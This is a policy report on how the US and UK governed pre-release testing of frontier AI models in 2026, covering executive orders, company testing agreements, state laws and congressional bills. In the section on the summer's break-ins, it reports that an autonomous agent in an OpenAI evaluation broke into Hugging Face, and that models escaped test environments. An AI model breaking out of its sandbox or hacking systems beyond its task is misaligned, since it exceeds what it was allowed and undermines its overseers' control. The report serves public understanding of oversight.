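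Officials were considering a mandate just when participation in voluntary review looked complete. The day before the May announcement, news reports described a plan to require pre-release review by executive order and named Anthropic's Mythos model as the catalyst. Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos was adept at finding software vulnerabilities and had strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. The warning therefore came from a company that was already cooperating.

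CAISI was in a weak position to run a mandatory scheme. Congress had not passed bills that would have given it a permanent basis in law. Its leadership was also vulnerable to political pressure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic.

### The draft that Trump pulled

Trump was due to sign an AI executive order by 21 May, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had wanted the government's access period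 cut from 90 days to 14. Trump settled on 30 days and signed the order in private on 2 June.

Sources disagree on whether the draft would have made testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes its 90 days of testing as mandatory. BGR treats the 90 days as voluntary and lists only two notable differences between the draft and the signed order: the shorter window and a formal role for the commerce secretary. A switch from compulsory to voluntary testing would have mattered far more than either, and a lobbying firm that informs clients would very likely have mentioned it. Lennett also calls the two texts nearly identical. So the idea of a mandate had probably been dropped before the draft reached Trump, and Sacks's objection shortened a voluntary window by 60 days. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, judged that Sacks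 had won a delay but lost the larger fight, since "practically the same document" was signed anyway.

### The order of 2 June, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order deals with frontier models, and agencies had 60 days to carry it out.

Section 3(a) covers the classified cyber benchmark. The NSA director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not know how close its next model is to the threshold.

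Section 3(b)(i) lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is covered. Testers need access to a model to measure it, so the government presumably can't designate an unreleased model if its developer doesn't take part. It could still test the model after release, but anyone could use the model by then, so the review would no longer serve its purpose.

Section 3(b)(ii), the 30-day clause, is optional, and its period ends on the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". The press has often misdescribed it. Guldogan (2026), for example, wrote that companies must allow up to 30 days of evaluation before releasing a model to the public. For a model like Mythos, which went to selected partners first, the government's access would end before the partners' access began, and public release might come much later. The clause does not have officials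 pass or fail the model when their access ends. It also calls for protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, which addresses one of the reasons developers are reluctant.

Under section 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. This clause probably gives officials the most influence over a release, because they help pick the first customers of any company that joins.

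Section 3(c) stops agencies from treating this section as authority for licensing, but not from using powers that Congress gave them elsewhere. It also does not cover other kinds of compulsion, such as reporting duties and export controls.

Lawyers and lobbyists saw the order as a possible first step toward compulsory review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but notes the institutions it builds, including the NSA's benchmarks. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* warns that participation may become an industry norm, and BGR reported that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Once the government has a threshold, a testing process and trained staff, a later Congress could make review compulsory with a short bill.

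### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in June

Within weeks, the government used another power when the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Anthropic. The order covered the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials were concerned that users could circumvent their safeguards. It was formally a limit on exports, but it worked as a recall because Anthropic responded by cutting off all users. Anthropic eventually made changes to meet the objections, according to The Straits Times.

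Around 25 June, news outlets reported that the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Altman wrote in a staff memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. He told officials that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called it the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. Hashim welcomed the government's willingness to act but criticised it for having no defined standard for when a model is safe to release.

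The confidential request to Meta became public between these two events, when The New York Times reported it on 23 June, less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic. Meta did not reject the request. "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon," the company told Reuters.

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI in June 2026 | What the government did | Legal power |
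|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since 2024, renegotiated in 2026 | Barred foreign nationals from two models | Export controls |
| OpenAI | Since 2024, renegotiated in 2026 | Told it to hold back GPT-5.6 and approved customers one by one | None publicly named |
| Meta | None | Sent emails asking it to sign | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which had cooperated the longest, faced the heaviest intervention, while Meta, which had stayed out of the scheme, received a request. The most likely reason is the difference in their models' capabilities. Officials acted against Anthropic and OpenAI because of cyber risk, and they may have thought Meta's models less dangerous. If so, the official response depended more on how dangerous a company's models seemed than on whether the company had joined the scheme.

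This could make other companies warier of voluntary review, because officials who learn from a review that a model's safeguards are weak can restrict the model under another law. It is not publicly known whether CAISI's testing prompted the order to Anthropic, but a developer deciding whether to join has to allow for the possibility. In the six-firm example, this risk would be an extra cost of joining, on top of the existing cost of 2 per firm.

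### What "voluntary" meant

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the American arrangement as a system of soft compliance. She argued that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, the company has no real room to refuse, whatever the programme is called. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, presents her argument alongside the June interventions.

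OpenAI's case supports her. Nobody has publicly identified a law that required the company to hold back GPT-5.6, but it complied anyway. It had just seen the government take two of its rival's models off the market. In March, the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. Of all the federal measures against AI companies that year, the designation most plainly punished a refusal, though Anthropic had refused a set of military uses, not a review of its models.

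Meta, by contrast, faced no publicly known restriction on its models in the months after it said it hoped to sign a testing agreement soon. No announcement or press report of a signed agreement had appeared by early December, more than five months later. The government might have kept a signature quiet, but NIST had issued a press release for the agreements in May, and Meta would have had reason to end the bad publicity. Meta's representatives attended a White House briefing in August, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke to Trump by phone that month and signed an accord with him in September.

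So a company could decline or delay the review with few consequences, which makes the programme voluntary in the ordinary sense. But it could not count on being able to release a model that alarmed the White House. The government's power over a release came from export controls and from companies' fear of what else the government might do, and neither depended on whether a company had signed with CAISI.

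Meta has not published a reason for the delay beyond "working through the details". In an August essay, Zuckerberg argued that holding a model back for as little as a month would put America's lead over China at significantly greater risk, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*. The government's window is about a month. But in September he said Meta had postponed Muse by several months for its own safety tests and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He evidently accepts some delay, and seems to object to officials controlling it. He argued that labs should earn the government's trust by relying on a wide range of outside advisers and evaluators.

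When Meta launched its next model, Muse Wonder, in October, it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, met the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With protections in place, Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). These ratings are Meta's own, and CAISI's agreements exist to check this kind of judgement. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the high-risk finding would show up in tests of those versions.

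### A framework that nobody outside could read

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, who gave no details. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the text shortly before they were due to be briefed on it. More than a dozen companies attended the briefing on 4 August. Afterwards it was still unclear whether the framework was final, because attendees were discussing another meeting to settle details.

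Two people who attended said that officials had limited the tests to closed models for now, 高 reports. Closed models run on the developer's own servers, whereas the public can download the weights of an open-weight model. The exemption covers open-weight models from Chinese developers, who release many of the strongest ones. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned through an alliance against early restrictions on open models. The government can download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's consent, but only after release, when nobody can recall it. Meta offers Muse Wonder through its own programming interface, so the exemption would not cover that model unless Meta also released the weights.

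The secrecy about who takes part also makes the scheme less of a threat to companies that stay out, since legislators can't cite a company's absence if they don't know about it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the text. The White House did not answer repeated requests for comment from CBS News.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August briefing, asking what standards officials used to evaluate models and questioning the basis for the export restrictions on Anthropic. They wanted Congress to write public rules to replace the administration's shifting instructions. As 高 summarises it, their complaint was about arbitrary treatment of companies that had taken part, rather than about a company that had stayed out.

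### The regulator that became an accord

OpenAI and Anthropic also complained that the reviews were inconsistent. Partly in response, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator that would examine advanced models before release and give companies a large say. Of the ideas the administration considered after June, this was the closest to a mandate. Bessent's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar in a July essay.

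Zuckerberg spoke against the plan when Trump called him in the week of 17 August, a senior White House official told Politico. But another person briefed on the call said that Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to drop it, and had instead urged him to appoint people who shared his light-touch views. Mint carried both accounts.

Constantin (2026) argued on 4 September, in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, that every binding review proposed in Washington had become voluntary. The mandatory review that officials discussed in early May fits this pattern. The 90-day draft probably does not, because it seems to have been voluntary already.

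On 29 September Trump signed an agreement with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. News reports use two names for the same document. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it on Truth Social as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super intelligence" was his new term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

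The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

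None of these layers gives the government access to a model, so Meta's signature on the accord does not replace a testing agreement, which the company had not announced. The accord and the CAISI agreements also involve different sets of companies. Nvidia signed the accord but was not among the companies reported to have CAISI agreements, while Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord.

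Zuckerberg started thinking about what became the pact at a state dinner the week before, a source told Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Together with his August call, this looks like an attempt to pre-empt regulation through self-regulation, since the head of the company that had held out against government testing helped design an arrangement in which companies hire their own auditors. But the account of the pact's origin rests on one anonymous source, and Zuckerberg's motive is uncertain. The text he signed also fits poorly with this interpretation, because in it the companies accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

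As pre-emption would predict, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. He said this after a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments, the kind of accident that often leads to regulation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Londono (2026) of the free-market Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, thought it was in many ways a positive step but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

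The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the signatories. The White House then announced that each company had agreed to set up its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by that date how they will put their internal controls in place, and minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is softer. Reuters reports that companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January. The announcement, as reported by Reuters, contains no penalty for missing a deadline.

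### Which steps answered a refusal

Only the emails to Meta were clearly a response to a company's absence. Their purpose was to get Meta to sign, but by December they had not visibly led to a signature or to anything stronger.

The compulsory measures applied to companies that were taking part. Biden imposed his reporting duty after every company named in July had signed, and his officials were already working on an order by then. Trump's administration restricted Anthropic's models and held up OpenAI's because of what the models could do. His advisers discussed mandatory review in May because of Mythos, and Bessent proposed a regulator in response to complaints from companies inside the scheme.

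The strong claim fails so far at the federal level, because Meta held out and no mandate followed. The weak claim requires that an official or legislator cited Meta's absence as a reason to legislate. The senators' letter cited the administration's inconsistency instead, and the officials who pressed Meta did so in confidence. The request to Meta may have made some of those officials more willing to support a law, but they have not said so publicly.

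Five months is also a short time to judge by, and Trump's opposition to new rules could hide an effect that would appear under another president. A missed deadline under the accord would be a clearer test than Meta's silence over the summer. Trump published the signatories' names, so if a company has no auditor by 31 December, legislators will know which company it is and what it promised.

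## United States: state laws and bills in Congress

American frontier developers' main legal duties now come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models since September 2025, while no comparable bill in Congress had become law by early December 2026. The state laws require developers to publish documents and report incidents. None requires them to submit models for government testing, which Meta had not agreed to do.

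### California's first attempt

California came close to enacting a tougher law in 2024. SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered companies whose AI systems cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to test their models and guard against harms such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and let the state's attorney general sue them if their technology hurt people (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, NPR). Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told Myrow that the makers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the bill required of them. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and Elon Musk supported it.

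Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The legislature had passed the bill even though companies were joining the federal voluntary schemes, and no company's refusal prompted the bill or the veto.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend what the state should do. In 2025, Wiener introduced a bill about transparency. Bills in other states also shifted toward transparency, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the shift partly to the fight over SB 1047, especially its provisions on developers' liability.

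### Three disclosure laws

Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

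New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsors dropped the ban in negotiations, and she signed a version close to California's law that December. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

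Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found the three laws very similar, with the prominent exception that Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

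| Scheme | Binding? | What developers do | Government testing of models | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Test before release, report capabilities, share information about risks | Not required | None |
| CAISI agreements, since 2024 | No | Let officials test their models | Yes, often before release | None |
| Accord of September 2026 | No | Set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor, form a board committee | Not required | None |
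| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | As in California and New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |

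A developer could obey all three laws without any official examining its models before release. The laws also let each company decide much of what goes into its framework, so a company that commits to little is unlikely to violate it. Illinois's auditors will face the same limit, because their job is to check compliance.

### What the states gave as their reasons

In paragraph (l) of the findings that open *SB 53*, the California Legislature said that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks a voluntary best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

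This is the best support so far for the weak claim, because a legislature wrote into the law that incomplete voluntary participation was a reason for compulsion. But the gap it described was in published reports, and the law addresses it by requiring more of them. The legislature also gave separate reasons in its other findings, including the risk of AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, the recommendations of Newsom's expert group and testimony at hearings.

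The Office of Sen. Scott Wiener said that several California developers had designed industry-leading safety practices and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. In this account, the law drew its content from the companies that took part and was made binding because others fell short.

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act relied only on companies' participation in a voluntary code to support their bill. Opponents had told them that the largest developers could not follow such rules. In August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code, which contained similar rules. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores responded that this showed how absurd the arguments against their bill were (Office of State Sen. Andrew Gounardes, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the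 RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025). High participation thus helped the sponsors answer an objection instead of pre-empting the law.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", as quoted in WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so together their laws could work as a national standard.

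Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

### Who would test and who could block

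By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier models, none of which is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The American AI Security Act, described earlier, is narrower but would do the most to make the existing voluntary testing compulsory.

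| Proposal | Status | Who examines models | Who could stop a model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced 23 July, under revision | Private evaluators licensed by Commerce | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Main rules due 180 days after enactment |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released 19 November | Government evaluators inside companies | The government, under emergency powers | Most measures start after 18 months |
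| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Evaluators under a Commerce regulator | The government, by withholding approval | Approval needed before release |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | 30 days per review, with a possible 30 more |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would place more duties on larger developers. The July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on it and report critical incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI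 spending would also have to give a licensed private evaluator access to unredacted records at any time.

If the evaluator concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The secretary could then suspend the model provisionally for up to 45 days or, after making a written finding, for up to 90 days, and could renew the order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

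Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without asking permission, and the government would have to act to stop it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the only one of the three major proposals with a full approval regime, would require approval before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would go further by requiring Congress itself to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. It is not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

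The July text would also have made the secretary's emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have made it harder to repeat the June restrictions on Anthropic, though officials could still have claimed to be acting on other grounds, such as export control.

Congress also has to decide between private and government testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a blueprint that similarly relies on private assessors. It argued that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warned that a duty to undergo CAISI's tests would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with their releases.

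Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June, would have kept federal model testing voluntary and overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws alone and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Transformer reports that the revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

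Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 senators needed to end most debates and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto by Trump.

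### The summer's break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent was in an internal evaluation that prompts models to find and exploit security flaws. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

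The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add model containment rules to it because of the same breach (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

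The House received the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill, but the act grew out of the June draft, so the breach does not explain it. Bullock traces the change in Washington's attitude to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting the government test their models.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, they asked the government to back an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development.

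Sponsors have cited the incidents when explaining their bills. When Representative Sara Jacobs introduced the SAFE AI outline, she complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Neither mentioned Meta or any company's refusal of a review.

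Schiff came closer in September, when he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation was needed to make independent monitors inside AI companies "a requirement of all companies". In October, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he added that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its rivals, which makes self-regulation hard to sustain. This is the free-riding problem from the six-firm example. His argument rests on the risk that some companies will not take part, so it would apply even if Meta had signed.

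Gottheimer's bill is the one most likely to be a response to Meta, judging by its content and timing. He announced it on 18 September, less than three months after Meta's absence became public, and it would change most for Meta, the only major American developer without a testing agreement. But he gave different reasons for it. According to MeriTalk, he told an audience in November that officials should look at powerful models before deployment and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He rejected voluntary testing as a substitute for oversight, but did not blame any company for declining it.

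### Voters, states and companies

The November elections gave legislators another reason to act. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. In a September AP-NORC poll about AI itself, 64% of Americans said it was developing too fast, the Associated Press reported.

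State laws have shaped the federal bills too. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which first appeared in Biden's revoked order and was then adopted by California. It also copies, almost unchanged, California's measure of catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). Nat Purser, who works on policy at a research institute that favours mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that state legislation was increasing the pressure on Congress.

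It reappears in Anthropic's draft bill. The company shared the text privately with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described its terms in early November. Developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report incidents, and outside evaluators would regularly review them. The government could block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. No other agency could suspend a model. Later that month, Amodei's public outline went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and evaluators inside the labs with access similar to employees'.

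Anthropic had also supported SB 53, while trade groups representing other technology companies opposed it or demanded changes, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. With OpenAI's September request for national rules, two of the companies that had taken part longest in voluntary testing were asking Congress for a mandate before any company's refusal had led to one.

### Objections to the bills

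David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies write rules that suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge fits parts of Anthropic's earlier draft, which would make another order like June's harder to issue and would override some state laws. But the draft would also impose duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and Congress can adopt those duties without the parts that protect companies. Trahan's revision already rejects overriding stronger state laws with a federal one.

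Some critics say company plans are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Casar's reply to Amodei's outline: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar also repeated his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

Technology companies also complain about cost. NetChoice, a trade association, asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, arguing that it would add to a patchwork of state rules and misplace liability on developers (Hedger, 2025, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*). Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state laws burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion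 by 2035, but most of that is tax revenue it expects because it assumes AI would be adopted faster.

This argument is stronger against other state laws than against these three. Schruers' example was a conflict between online-safety laws that require age checks and laws that restrict the data needed for them. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the framework and audit duties. Compliance may still be costly for a company just above that line, and California's legislature has said it may need to extend its rules to smaller developers.

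The objection about China applies more to an approval regime than to disclosure. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident does not delay a release, but waiting for permission does, and no American law binds a Chinese developer before its model reaches the United States. Schiff accepts that the problem is global and wants rules that do not weaken the country's ability to compete. Gottheimer's bill would limit the delay by letting a company go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline. He has also co-sponsored a bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but thinks American companies have room to slow down. He says Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is longer than the 30 days Gottheimer's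 bill would normally allow for a review.

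## United Kingdom: models the AI Security Institute could not test

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, but no law requires developers to let it test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that the institute had not tested. Three weeks later the press reported that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them.

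### How the institute gets access

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests. A developer chooses which model to offer, when to offer it and whether to supply a version with reduced safeguards. AISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. In 2024 the institute said it would not call any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

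Companies that submit models to AISI can expect skilled help with security. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. It also reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* puts the number of frontier models AISI has evaluated at more than 30.

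Companies promised this access in 2023. That June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers and a group of governments reached a non-binding agreement that governments should help test new models before and after release.

Several laboratories were slow to give the institute access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given it anything close to pre-release access. A House of Commons committee then said it was concerned that the institute, which could not compel companies to cooperate, might be having trouble getting models before release. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the committee also wanted the institute to name the models it had tested and summarise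 the results.

Access then improved without a law. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and by the end of that year the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. The new Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, and in November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make the voluntary agreements binding. The government has still not introduced the bill.

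Self-regulation may have pre-empted the bill, since better cooperation removed one of the obvious reasons for it. But the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, a reason that did not depend on how the companies behaved.

### September 2026

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. The United States had issued its export-control order on both models four days earlier, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

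Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a government spokesperson responded that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, only the week before. ITPro called the Mythos 5.1 launch the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. That is true only since mid-2024, because Politico had reported that Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 without such testing.

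On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partner countries saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

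| Model | When | Did AISI test it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | By June | Yes | Minister's statement to the Lords |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Yes | AISI director's letter to a Commons committee |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | AISI director's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports of the White House request |

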